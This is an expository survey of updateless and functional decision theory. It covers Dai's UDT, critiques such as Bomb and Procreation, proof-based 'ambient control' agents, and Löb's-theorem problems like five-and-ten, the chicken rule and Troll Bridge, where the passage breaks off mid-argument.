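UDT lets an agent choose as if it had made the commitment, even though it hadn't. Dai (2009) wrote the rule in *Towards a New Decision Theory* for a computer program that knows its own source code. The program treats the physical world as another program that runs it as a subroutine, but it doesn't know which world-program is the real one.

1. List the world-programs that might be real, with a prior probability for each and a utility for each way they might run.
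2. Receive an input X, which contains all of the agent's memories and sensory data.
3. For each possible output Y, suppose that the agent's program returns Y whenever it receives X. Estimate how every world-program would then run, including those that contain only a prediction of the output.
4. Calculate the expected utility of each Y with the prior probabilities from step 1, not with probabilities updated on X.
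5. Return the Y with the highest expected utility.

Step 3 requires the ability to judge what follows from an output before anyone has computed it. Dai called this ability a "mathematical intuition" and left open how it would work.

He applied the rule to counterfactual mugging by writing the problem as a short program in which the agent starts with $100. Under Nesov's labels for the coin, the tails branch runs her decision procedure and takes $100 if it returns "give $100". The heads branch runs Omega's prediction of the same output and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". If she gives, she ends with nothing on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. If she refuses, she ends with $100 either way. Giving therefore yields $4,950 more on average, as before.

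Dai used an urn with five red and five white balls to show that an agent who never updates can still learn. Someone draws the balls one at a time, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. She should start with 5/10 and, if the first ball is red, continue with 4/9, just as an agent who updates would. She receives the input "one red so far" only if the first ball was red. Her answer to that input makes no difference in the cases where the first ball is white, so those cases add the same amount to the value of every answer and she can ignore them.

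The two methods diverge only when the agent's output for X affects what happens in a world where she doesn't receive X. For example, if the coin lands heads, Omega doesn't ask her for $100, but it predicts what she would have done if asked.

### From single actions to whole policies

Dai's first rule chooses one output for one input. He showed in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy* (February 2010) that this isn't always enough. In his example, Omega copies the agent and tells one copy it is number 1 and the other it is number 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different letters and nothing if they choose the same one.

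If copy 1 thinks that copy 2 will choose the same letter as her, whichever letter she chooses, then A and B are both worth nothing. If she thinks copy 2 will choose the other letter, both are worth $10. Either way she faces a tie, and so does copy 2. If both copies break ties alphabetically, they both choose A and get nothing.

Dai's repair is to choose the whole policy at once. There are four ways to assign letters to the two numbers:

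| Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Each gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Both copies run the same calculation and break the tie between the two best policies in the same way, say in favour of the one higher in the table. Copy 1 then looks up her own number and chooses A, while copy 2 chooses B. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the repaired rule as a formula. For every policy f, the agent computes

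EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where E ranges over the possible courses of events, M(f, E) is the probability of E if she implements f, and U(E) is its utility. She finds the best policy, f\*, before she considers any input. When she receives X, she returns f\*(X).

Giving the agent a mathematical intuition that favours A for copy 1 and B for copy 2 would save the original rule only by solving the coordination problem for her in advance. FDT's formula, as Yudkowsky and Soares print it, also evaluates one output for one observation at a time, so it needs the same repair.

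### Bomb

MacAskill thinks that this way of choosing leads to absurd advice. In his best-known example, Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will slowly burn to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to find out which box she would take, and put a bomb in Left if and only if the prediction was "Right". The predictor erred only once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying that the prediction was "Right" and that the bomb was therefore in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

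CDT and EDT recommend Right. FDT and UDT recommend Left, because an agent with that policy almost always saves the $100 without finding a bomb. Suppose burning to death is as bad for her as losing D dollars. Before the prediction, a policy of taking Left has an expected cost of D dollars divided by a trillion trillion, while a policy of taking Right costs almost exactly $100. Left is the better policy unless D is more than a hundred trillion trillion.

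MacAskill objects that the agent can see the bomb. His principle of Guaranteed Payoffs says that an agent who is certain what each action would bring should take the action with the best outcome. He regards this as a minimum condition on any decision theory. (If nobody should ever be completely certain of such things, he adds, a similar principle for near-certainty will do.)

One commenter on his critique pointed out that the example doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If the simulated agent saw no bomb, it took Left, and a real agent who sees a bomb knows that the predictor has made a mistake. UDT then recommends Right, because her output on seeing a bomb has no bearing on the prediction. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) removes this ambiguity by stipulating that the predictor considered what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left.

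The commenter thought that this second version does count against UDT, at least as a theory for humans. An agent who sees a bomb can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. According to *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), Dai's central idea is that, until she learns which she is, she can act as if there were no fact of the matter. But an agent who cares only about herself may reason that if she is a simulation, her choice can do her no harm, and if she is real, Left will kill her, so she should take Right. UDT can't represent this preference. Its utilities apply to how whole worlds run, not to the agent's place in them, so it treats her as if she cared equally about all her copies.

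### Expected value in advance

In the same comments, Demski responds to the Bomb problem by arguing that UDT is optimal in a well-defined sense, since an agent who follows it has the highest expected utility according to her own prior. A gambler who accepts a bet at excellent odds may lose without having been wrong to bet. Likewise, an agent who takes Left and burns has lost a bet that she had only one chance in a trillion trillion of losing.

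MacAskill doubts that the prior is the right standard. Suppose an agent once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. MacAskill says that by her prior she should choose avocado, which is absurd. Demski answers that this confuses a fixed action with a policy. By her prior, "choose whichever I turn out to like" has a higher expected value than "choose avocado no matter what". Dai's urn example supports Demski, since an updateless agent does respond to evidence in it.

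This answer works for sandwiches, but in Bomb the best policy requires an action the agent knows will be disastrous. Demski thinks that anyone who poses a decision problem should say how agents come to face it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do across that whole process. Bomb includes a failure rate, so the outcomes with no bomb are part of the problem. MacAskill can accept that the failure rate describes how the agent came to face the bomb and still deny that it is a reason to burn.

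He also suspects that FDT's defenders have changed the subject. CDT and EDT evaluate acts, whereas the claim that FDT agents do best over a lifetime is about ways of deciding. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a causal theorist can recommend being disposed to take one box and still reject the act of taking only one. He adds that what kind of person to become also depends on the world, since nobody should want to follow FDT in a world where FDT agents are burned at the stake.

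Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal that rejected it, makes the same complaint in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, an agent can avoid ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that this is irrelevant to someone who is already being blackmailed. He also points out that refusing benefits the agent only in situations where no one has threatened her, and so she doesn't refuse. Similarly, paying Omega benefits the agent only in situations where she doesn't pay. He thinks that someone who judges an act by what happens when nobody performs it is no longer asking what would follow from the act.

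If people who resist blackmail do better in life, Schwarz would rather give agents different values than a different decision theory. A CDT agent who is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will also refuse to pay, and blackmailers who know this will leave her alone.

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) attributes many objections to FDT, including MacAskill's, to confusion about problems in which the agent's action and the prediction both depend on the agent's decision procedure. But MacAskill accepts this dependence in the Bomb problem and argues that it should not outweigh what the agent can see.

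### Procreation

In Schwarz's other example, which involves no predictor, a man is deciding whether to have a child. He is certain that having one would make his life miserable, but he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended staying childless, his father would probably have done so, and the man would never have existed. FDT therefore recommends having a child.

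Suppose a miserable life is worth 60 to him, a childless life 100, and never existing 0, and let p be the probability that he would not exist if FDT recommended childlessness. Under FDT, the expected value of having a child is 60, and that of staying childless is 100 × (1 − p). FDT therefore recommends having a child whenever p is above 40%, even though he knows that he exists and would be happier childless. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents in this situation have much worse lives than CDT agents.

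A defender can answer that this comparison unfairly favours CDT agents. A CDT son exists only because his father didn't follow CDT. If everyone in the family had followed it, the son would never have been born. But this reply also relies on counting a possibility that the son knows did not happen.

Procreation is in one way a harder case for FDT than Bomb. Before Omega's toss or the driver's offer, the agent would have wanted to commit to paying, so paying can look like keeping a promise she would have made. The son could not have made such a promise, because he didn't exist before his father's choice. His reason for having a child depends entirely on the claim that his output determines his father's.

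### Doubts from within the approach

In *UDT Shows That Decision Theory Is More Puzzling Than Ever* (2023), Dai wrote that he was no longer sure UDT was even on the right track. He thought academic philosophers might have taken more interest in this line of work if FDT's proponents had presented it as a source of new puzzles rather than a clear advance.

One of these puzzles concerns values that refer to the agent's own position, such as caring about *my* pain and not my copy's. Dai says that such values aren't stable when an agent reflects on them, and that UDT avoids this problem only by assuming the agent doesn't have them. Another puzzle is how humans can reason about logical correlations without access to their own source code.

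He also describes a population of mostly UDT agents and a few CDT agents, where nobody can tell which are which. They meet in random pairs to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. If the payoffs are those of the twin dilemma and 90% of the population follows UDT, UDT agents cooperate and average $900,000, while CDT agents defect and average 0.9 × $1,001,000 + 0.1 × $1,000, or $901,000. A CDT agent in this population would lose by converting to UDT, which makes it harder to claim that UDT is better by everyone's standards. Dai knew of no definitive solution to any of the problems on his list, and he has mostly given up decision theory for metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy works.

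Martín Soto's doubts concern the prior. He accepts that an agent who wants to maximise expected value by her prior should be updateless. But she must then decide in advance how far her later actions should depend on what she learns. The more they depend on it, the better she can respond to other agents, but the easier she may be to exploit. Soto argues that no rule settles this trade-off for every prior. Updateless agents with different priors may therefore adopt policies that clash, especially if they commit early. Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, since she responds to it only as her past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that his argument doesn't depend on that fear.

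A variant from the comments on Nesov's post shows how much the choice to pay can depend on the prior. No-mega is a second predictor, as honest as Omega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have *refused* to pay Omega. Let p be the prior probability of meeting No-mega, and suppose that otherwise the agent meets Omega. Before either meeting, a policy of paying Omega has an expected value of $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $10,000 × p, so the agent should pay only if p is below about 33%. An agent who started with a higher p keeps her $100 when she meets Omega, even though she now knows which predictor she has met, while an agent who started with a lower p pays in the same situation.

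These disputes continued in 2026. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* reports its writer's impression, not based on a survey, that almost all analytic philosophers who sympathise with the rationalist community, where FDT arose, complain of the community's philosophical errors, especially in decision theory. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* is more conciliatory. It keeps FDT's practical recommendations but bases them on something like cooperation with one's past self, which it treats as a consideration separate from decision theory. This concedes part of the critics' point, since they can agree that such cooperation is worthwhile and still deny that it maximises utility now. The idea is harder to apply to Procreation, where the son had no past self when his father chose.

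## Finding what a decision controls by proof

An agent who chooses among whole policies still has to know what depends on her output. In TDT, whoever draws the diagram supplies this knowledge. In UDT, it comes from a "mathematical intuition" that Dai left unspecified. *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) described a program that finds these dependencies itself by proving theorems. A few weeks later, *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) developed the idea under the name "ambient control".

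### Constant programs

A control problem usually comes with a control variable. Someone adjusting a thermostat knows that the room's temperature depends on the setting, so she looks for the setting that gives the temperature she wants. Nesov considers problems with no such variable. The agent is a program, agent(), that returns a number standing for its action, and the world is another program, world(), that returns the payoff. Both are constant programs, meaning they take no input and their code alone determines their output. The agent has the source code of both.

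Here is Newcomb's problem in this form, with 1 for taking only box B and 2 for taking both boxes:

```
world():
    from_B = 1,000,000 if agent() = 1, otherwise 0
    from_A = 1,000 if agent() = 2, otherwise 0
    return from_B + from_A
```

The first line contains the prediction and the second contains the act. We could replace each of the two calls to agent() with the full text of agent(), and then nothing in world() could vary. It would be one long calculation with one answer, like 6288 + 1048, so the decision does not enter world() at those calls.

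The model leaves out observations. Nesov would add them by letting the agent return a program that takes an observation as input, which amounts to returning a policy.

Agent() can't find the best act by running world() unmodified, because world() runs agent(), which would run world() again, without end. It could instead replace both calls to agent() in world() with 1, run the result, do the same with 2, and choose the number that gives the higher payoff. Commenters on both posts suggested this substitution, and it works here, but it fails if the predictor is a program that doesn't look like agent().

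### Slepnev's algorithm

Slepnev's agent reasons about world() without running it:

1. Go through every proof up to a fixed length in a formal theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers.
2. Whenever a proof establishes a statement of the form "if agent() = a, then world() = u", record a and u.
3. At the end of the search, find the record with the highest u.
4. Return the a from that record.

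(If the search finds nothing, Slepnev suggests returning a random act or zero.)

In Newcomb's problem, the agent soon finds two short proofs. If agent() = 1, the first line of world() gives 1,000,000 and the second gives 0, so world() = 1,000,000. If agent() = 2, the lines give 0 and 1,000, so world() = 1,000. Neither proof depends on how agent() works. The agent returns 1, which makes the first statement's condition true, so world() returns 1,000,000.

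Nesov calls proved statements of this kind moral arguments because proving them can justify an act, though they have nothing to do with ethics. One commenter thought the agent would need an extra axiom to get from its moral arguments to the conclusion that agent() = 1. Nesov replied that it doesn't, because the program works by acting on the arguments.

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives a version that goes through the outcomes from best to worst, looks for a proof that some act leads to each one, and returns the first act for which it finds a proof. The paper applies it to a prisoner's dilemma between identical programs, where mutual cooperation pays each player 2, mutual defection pays each 1, a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The search finds no proof that either act leads to 3, so it tries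 2, finds a proof that cooperating leads there, and cooperates.

### A predictor with different code

Nesov's second version of Newcomb's problem replaces the first call with agent2(), a differently written program that is known to give the same output as agent():

```
world2():
    from_B = 1,000,000 if agent2() = 1, otherwise 0
    from_A = 1,000 if agent() = 2, otherwise 0
    return from_B + from_A
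```

Now only the second line mentions agent(). Someone who assumes the decision affects the outcome only through this explicit call will hold agent2() fixed and compare the acts within each of the middle columns below.

| | If agent2() = 1 | If agent2() = 2 | Payoff the agent proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent() = 1 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| agent() = 2 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

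An agent that can prove agent2() = agent() will conclude that if it returns 1, agent2() does too and world2() pays $1,000,000, and that if it returns 2, world2() pays $1,000. It therefore takes one box. Taking both boxes looks $1,000 better in either column, but that comparison relies on the payoffs $0 and $1,001,000, which can't occur because agent() and agent2() always return the same number.

If that proof is longer than the limit, and agent2() also takes too long to evaluate, the agent may not be able to prove a payoff for either act, in which case it falls back on its default. A causal agent still has a reason to take both boxes, since that pays $1,000 more whatever agent2() returns.

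The third version passes the agent's act to the world as an input:

```
world3(action):
    from_B = 1,000,000 if agent2() = 1, otherwise 0
    from_A = 1,000 if action = 2, otherwise 0
    return from_B + from_A
```

This is the same problem as before, but the code labels only one of the two places where the decision matters. Nesov calls the temptation to consider only the labelled place explicit dependence bias. His remedy is to replace "action" with agent(), which turns world3() back into world2(), and then work out all the dependences from scratch. The usual payoff table for Newcomb's problem can lead to the same mistake, because the agent chooses a row while the column is taken as given.

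Slepnev's example, with two calls to agent(), doesn't distinguish this method from CDT. A later forum post, *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, models a causal agent as one that runs the code it can and treats the output of all other code as unknown and independent of its choice. The post's writer says in the comments that when both calls are to the same function, even this agent knows that it influences both, so it takes one box. It takes both boxes only if the predictor is a separate function, as in Nesov's second version.

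### How an agent can control a fixed output

The code of world2() fixes its output, but agent() still has something to decide. Calculating world2() requires calculating agent(), so the code fixes the output through the decision, as with the block universe.

In Nesov's explanation, the code determines every fact about the two programs, but the agent has proved only some of these facts. Usually it can't prove in advance what it will return. It can still make the statement "agent() = 1" true by returning 1, which also makes true whatever follows from that statement, including that world2() pays $1,000,000.

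The agent can't prove what it will return within the limit on proof length. A longer proof exists, because the program eventually stops and a complete record of its run would be a proof. But that record includes checking every proof up to the limit, so it is longer than the limit. A shorter proof would have to show that the agent won't find a proof of a higher payoff for another act. Slepnev pointed out in the comments on his post that the agent would then be assuming that its own theory is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Someone else who uses longer proofs or stronger axioms may still be able to predict the agent.

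### Why the untaken act looks possible

Suppose the agent returns 1. Then "world2() = 1,000" is false, and as impossible as a wrong answer to a sum. Yet the agent has correctly proved "if agent() = 2, then world2() = 1,000". In formal logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so "if agent() = 2, then world2() = 2,000" is also true. If the agent proved both statements, it would learn that taking both boxes is impossible.

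A commenter on Slepnev's post spelled out why this doesn't happen:

1. Suppose the agent proves both statements about taking both boxes.
2. World2() can't return both 1,000 and 2,000, so the agent can prove that agent() is not 2.
3. Anything follows from a supposition that the theory has refuted, so the agent can also prove "if agent() = 2, then world2() = 1,000,000,000".
4. This is more than it can prove for taking one box, so it returns 2.
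5. The theory has now proved that agent() is not 2, although agent() is 2. A consistent theory of arithmetic can't get such a calculation wrong, so the agent never proves both statements.

This argument assumes that the limit leaves room for the extra lines in steps 2 and 3. It also assumes that arithmetic is consistent, so the agent can't use the argument to rule out the second act. The agent finds exactly one payoff for each act, and both acts appear possible. Some other methods of choosing by proof need repairs because they are open to spurious proofs, which are valid but recommend a bad act.

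The axioms an agent reasons from must not include its rule for choosing. Another commenter proposed an axiom that the agent never takes an act with a lower proved payoff than some other act. Nesov showed that this leads to a contradiction. In Newcomb's problem, the agent could use the axiom to prove that it won't take both boxes. It could then prove that taking both would pay a billion dollars, since anything follows from a supposition it has proved false. The axiom would then imply that it won't take one box either, although it must do one or the other.

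Nesov concludes that a problem statement needn't include counterfactual worlds or say what depends on the decision, because the agent can recover both from the definition of the actual world. The counterfactual worlds don't need assigned values either, because the agent cares only about the payoff in the actual world. A figure such as $1,000 for taking both boxes is a by-product of the agent's proofs.

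As a commenter on Slepnev's post observed, the argument guarantees only that the agent will receive the payoff it proved for the act it takes. It does not show that the figure for the untaken act is correct. For that act, "the payoff would have been u" has no clear meaning beyond its role in the algorithm. Slepnev replied to a related question that people outside the problem can try different versions of agent() in the same world and compare the results.

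That test works in the first version of Newcomb's problem, where replacing agent() changes both the act and the prediction. In the second version, someone who replaces agent() but leaves agent2() alone will find that two-boxers get $1,000 more. To find that one-boxers get more, she has to replace agent2() as well, so she must decide whether agent2() depends on agent() before she can run the test. A causal theorist can therefore accept all of the agent's theorems and still take both boxes, because the theorems aren't about what the act causes.

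### Comparison with TDT and UDT

Nesov chose the word "ambient" because the agent has influence wherever something provably follows from its output, rather than from any particular location. Part of the agent's task is to find out where it has this influence.

| | How the agent learns what depends on its output | What it needs in advance |
|---|---|---|
| TDT | The modeller draws arrows | A causal graph with nodes for computations |
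| UDT | An unspecified "mathematical intuition" estimates it | Possible world-programs, with probabilities and utilities |
| Ambient control | The agent proves it | The source code of the agent and the world |

Nesov counts UDT as an instance of ambient control because Dai's agent also infers the dependences automatically. *Towards a New Decision Theory* had already described a case like agent2(), in which a subroutine is written differently from the agent but always gives the same output. In another of Dai's examples, a subroutine returns only the first bit of the agent's output.

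LessWrong Wiki's *Ambient decision theory* describes the approach as a variant of UDT that uses first-order logic instead of mathematical intuition. It adds that UDT is known mainly for not updating on observations, whereas ambient decision theory focuses on how an agent can control what a fixed definition turns out to define. Nesov's *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control* extends the approach to definitions other than programs.

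With a proof, unlike a diagram, nobody has to locate the agent in the world. Soares and Fallenstein point out that drawing the diagram's arrows would require recognising the agent's algorithm even in a disguised copy, and saying how a change in its output affects other algorithms that are merely correlated with it. A proof about the payoff covers both steps, but a heavily disguised copy is still difficult to handle and may make the proof very long.

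### What the method costs

Slepnev calls the algorithm "completely impractical". If a formal language has 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 strings of 100 symbols to check, and few interesting proofs are that short. He suggests that a more realistic agent might check proofs that others give it, for example by reading books on game theory. Soares and Fallenstein's version doesn't limit the length of proofs, so it needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will ever stop. They think this is forgivable because they are trying to define the best act, not to build a usable program.

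The agent also needs the complete source code of itself and the world, which no human has. Even with the code, it can do well in general only if the payoff depends solely on its output. If the payoff could also depend on how agent() works or how many steps it takes, then for any agent there could be a world() that penalises it, so no agent would do well in every world.

Nesov cites an earlier result of Slepnev's as evidence that agents can find the proofs they need in a harder problem. In *AI cooperation in practice*, two programs play a prisoner's dilemma. Each knows the other's code and cooperates if it finds a proof that both will return the same output. Slepnev offered a tentative proof that they would both cooperate, even with different proof systems and limits on proof length. This supports Nesov's claim less than it seems to, because the programs don't compare payoffs. Slepnev explained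 that the result worked because the programs were instructed to cooperate on finding such a proof. He thought even slightly unequal payoffs would leave programs that maximise their own payoffs "back to square one".

Another limitation is that the agent can act only on what it can prove. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With their payoffs, cooperating yields 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 on average, and defecting yields 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. But the agent can't prove that cooperating leads to 2, because one time in five it leads to 0. If world() returned the average instead of the result of a single game, the agent could prove the figures 1.6 and 1.4 and cooperate. But someone would have to know the 80% in advance, and averaging wouldn't help with a mathematical fact that the agent hasn't been able to prove.

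One commenter suggested allowing an unproved assumption X. The agent would look for proofs of "if X and agent() = a, then world() = u" and give more weight to those in which X is short. Slepnev replied that X could be "false", which is very short and implies any payoff.

An agent could instead use conditional probabilities, as EDT does, but in a deterministic world these are undefined for every act except the one the agent takes. Adding a little randomness gives every act a nonzero probability but creates a different problem. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that almost always takes an inferior act and takes the best one only when cosmic rays have corrupted it. Given that it takes the best act, it has probably been corrupted and would pay a large sum to be reset, so the best act may look worse than the inferior one.

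Logicians have made progress on how to assign confidence to statements that haven't been proved. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day while a slower process proves theorems. An agent could use these probabilities to estimate whether another program will cooperate before it has a proof either way. But the agent also needs to know what would follow from each act it could take, and giving high confidence only to true statements isn't enough for that.

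A commenter on Slepnev's post illustrated this with a world that pays $1,000 if agent() = 1 and $5 otherwise. Suppose the agent is 99% confident that "if agent() = 1, then world() = 1" and equally confident that "if agent() = 2, then world() = 5". It returns 2 and gets $5. Both statements are then true, the first only because the agent didn't return 1. If the agent had relied on proof, it would have found that returning 1 pays $1,000. Slepnev concluded that a "mathematical intuition" of the kind UDT requires could be completely correct and still lead to terrible decisions.

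## When the proofs recommend the wrong action, and the repairs

An agent that relies on proofs can still be misled by "if … then" statements that are true only because their "if" part is false. If it can prove which act it will take, it can also prove that any other act leads to any outcome at all. A spurious proof is a valid proof that an act leads to a bad outcome, but it exists only because the agent doesn't take that act.

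An agent like Slepnev's, which takes the action with the highest proved payoff, never gets into this position. As Nesov argues, if it proved that it would return 2 and still had time to search, it could also prove an enormous payoff for returning 1. It would then return 1, contradicting its own proof, which a consistent agent can't do.

This protection works only if the ruled-out act appears so good that the agent would take it. But the same false supposition would also have let the agent prove that returning 1 yields nothing. An agent that stops searching when it finds such a proof has no reason to return 1, so its choice is consistent with the proof.

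### The five-and-ten problem

An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use this choice to show how a reasonable-looking program can go wrong. In the notation used above, their example is:

```
world():
    return 10 if agent() = 10, otherwise 5

agent():
    for each proof up to a large limit:
        if it proves "if agent() = 5, then world() = x,
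                and if agent() = 10, then world() = y" with x > y:
            return 5
    return 10
```

The agent takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that the $5 is better. Surprisingly, if the limit on its proof search is large enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in the 1950s. If a theory can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. With □ for "it is provable that", this reads:

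□(□P → P) → □P

One might have hoped that a theory of arithmetic could vouch for all its own proofs. By Löb's theorem, it can vouch only for proofs of statements that it can prove anyway. (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where P is a contradiction.)

Now let P be the statement "if agent() = 5, then world() = 5, and if agent() = 10, then world() = 0".

1. Suppose that P is provable.
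2. The agent then finds a proof in which x is greater than y, so it returns 5.
3. The first half of P is true, because world() returns 5. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't return 10.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. Steps 1 to 3 rely only on the code of the two programs, so the theory can prove this too.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

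The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that the $10 would bring it nothing, and the proof is valid because it takes the $5. None of these steps is a logical mistake, and giving the agent more time to think doesn't help.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they rigged the example slightly by making the $10 the default. If the agent instead looked for any proofs about its payoffs, shortest first, and took the better act, it would take the $10, because the honest proofs are very short. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) adds a long calculation to the branch of world() that pays $10, without changing the result. An honest proof then has to work through the calculation, while a spurious proof can ignore that branch and stay about as short as before. An agent that tries short proofs first may therefore find the spurious one first.

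The same post describes an agent that checks proofs from a helper program and acts on the valid ones. The helper searches for a self-fulfilling proof that the $5 is best, and by Löb's theorem it finds one. The proof is valid, so it passes the agent's check, and the agent takes the $5. Slepnev had suggested that a realistic agent might rely on proofs that others supply, but this example shows that checking their validity isn't enough to make relying on them safe.

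### Which search orders are safe

Löb's theorem can mislead an agent in this way only if the agent knows something about the order in which it searches. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) works out which orders cause this problem. The agent in the paper has a halting oracle, so it can check whether any given statement is provable. For each act, it goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove the act yields. It then takes the act with the highest recorded payoff.

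Suppose this agent tries $0 first for the $10 bill and $5 first for the $5 bill. If the theory proved that the agent won't take the $10, it would also prove that taking the $10 pays $0. The agent would then record $0 for the $10 bill and $5 for the $5 bill, and would take the $5. So if the theory proves that the agent won't take the $10, the agent won't take it. By Löb's theorem, the theory does prove that the agent won't take the $10, and the agent takes the $5.

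The remedy is to try the highest possible payoff first. If the theory then proved that the agent won't take the $10, the agent would record the highest payoff for that bill and take it, or take another act that the theory had also ruled out. Either way, the theory would have proved something false. Benson-Tilsen shows that no other search order guarantees the best result for an agent of this kind that knows in advance only the acts and the possible payoffs. This helps to explain why Slepnev's original algorithm, which keeps the highest payoff it has proved, avoids this error. Soares and Fallenstein's version, which starts with the best outcome and works down, has the same protection.

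### The chicken rule

An agent can also have this protection as an explicit rule. Nesov thought of it in 2011, and Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, built it into an algorithm:

1. If the theory proves that agent() is not a, for some act a, return a immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each act a, find a payoff u such that the theory proves "if agent() = a, then world() = u".
3. Return the act with the highest u.

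Slepnev calls step 1 playing chicken with the universe, and others call it the chicken rule. In the five-and-ten problem, the theory can prove from the code of world() alone that taking the $10 pays $10. If it also proved that taking the $10 pays $0, it would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. Step 1 would then make the agent take the $10, so the theory would have proved a falsehood. So if the theory proves only truths, it doesn't prove the spurious $0 payoff, and the agent takes the $10.

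If the theory is sound, step 1 never makes the agent do anything. It only prevents the theory from proving that the agent will reject a particular act. Benson-Tilsen finds this unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. He also doesn't know whether an agent that could rewrite its code would keep the rule.

The first step requires the agent to know that no proof of a certain kind exists, however long. No finite search can establish that, so Slepnev gives the agent a halting oracle. He prefers this to his earlier limit on proof length, an arbitrary number that nothing in world() determined. With the oracle, the agent chooses well in a clear sense, because whenever the theory proves that some act is best, the agent takes it.

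A real computer would have to limit its proof searches. Suppose it looks for payoffs in proofs of up to L lines. If a true payoff and a spurious one for the same act both had proofs that short, combining them would prove, in little more than 2L lines, that the agent doesn't take the act. An agent that searched for such refutations up to a slightly higher limit than that would find this one and take the act, so a sound theory can't contain both proofs. But if the proof of the true payoff is longer than L lines, as it may be when world() contains a long calculation, this argument doesn't rule out the spurious proof.

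Limited computing power does not necessarily exempt an agent from Löb's theorem. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for reasoners with limited memory and processing speed, and uses it to study cooperation between programs.

### How well agents in provability logic can do

Provability logic is a formal system for studying what theories of arithmetic can express about their own proofs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Gödel's and Löb's theorems inspired it, and logicians have studied it since the early 1970s. Researchers used it to write agents and worlds as formulas containing □, so that they could prove general results about them. One such agent, called modal UDT, goes through the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first act that provably leads to one.

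*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* compares modal UDT with any rival decision rule that provability logic can express. If modal UDT's axioms are true and prove which act the rival takes in a given problem and what outcome it gets, modal UDT does at least as well. It can prove that taking the rival's act would lead to the rival's outcome, so it either takes that act or has already found another that is at least as good. A comment on the post adds that a strong enough axiom about the consistency of arithmetic can replace special axioms about the rival.

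The result holds only for problems that are "provably extensional", which means the theory can prove that the outcome depends only on the agent's act, not on how the agent chose it. Even among these problems, no single agent always does best. For any decision rule, one can design a world that computes what the rule would do there, then gives the best outcome to agents that act differently and the second-best to agents that act the same way, including any agent that follows the rule. Modal UDT with stronger axioms can get the best outcome in that world, but it is then a different agent, and another world can be designed in which it gets only the second-best. The theorem therefore guarantees that suitable axioms exist for each problem, but not that one set of axioms suits every problem.

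The condition also excludes some predictors. It allows a world that runs the agent's code, as in the simplest program for Newcomb's problem, but not a world whose predictor fills the box only if it can *prove* what the agent will do. In one such world, the agent gets a prize if arithmetic proves that it returns 1 there, and in another, it gets a prize if arithmetic proves that it returns 2 there. An agent that always returns 1 wins in the first world, and one that always returns 2 wins in the second, but no provability-logic agent wins in both.

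This is because such an agent's act depends on the world only through what is provable. If arithmetic were inconsistent, everything would be provable, and the agent would return the same number in both worlds. Arithmetic can prove this implication. If the agent won both prizes, arithmetic would also prove that it returns different numbers in the two worlds. Arithmetic would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed it can't do unless it is inconsistent. Being unable to win both prizes is a serious limitation for an approach meant mainly to deal with predictors.

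### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule stops one kind of self-fulfilling proof but allows another. Demski's post *Troll Bridge* gives an example, with results he credits to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. In the first version, a dumb reason means that the agent's theory of arithmetic is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and wading through the stream below instead is worth 0. The agent takes the act with the highest payoff it can prove and stays off the bridge if there is a tie.

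1. Suppose the theory proves that crossing pays −10, and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent would cross only if it had proved a better payoff for crossing. The theory has then proved two different payoffs for something the agent really does, so it is inconsistent.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing pays −10.
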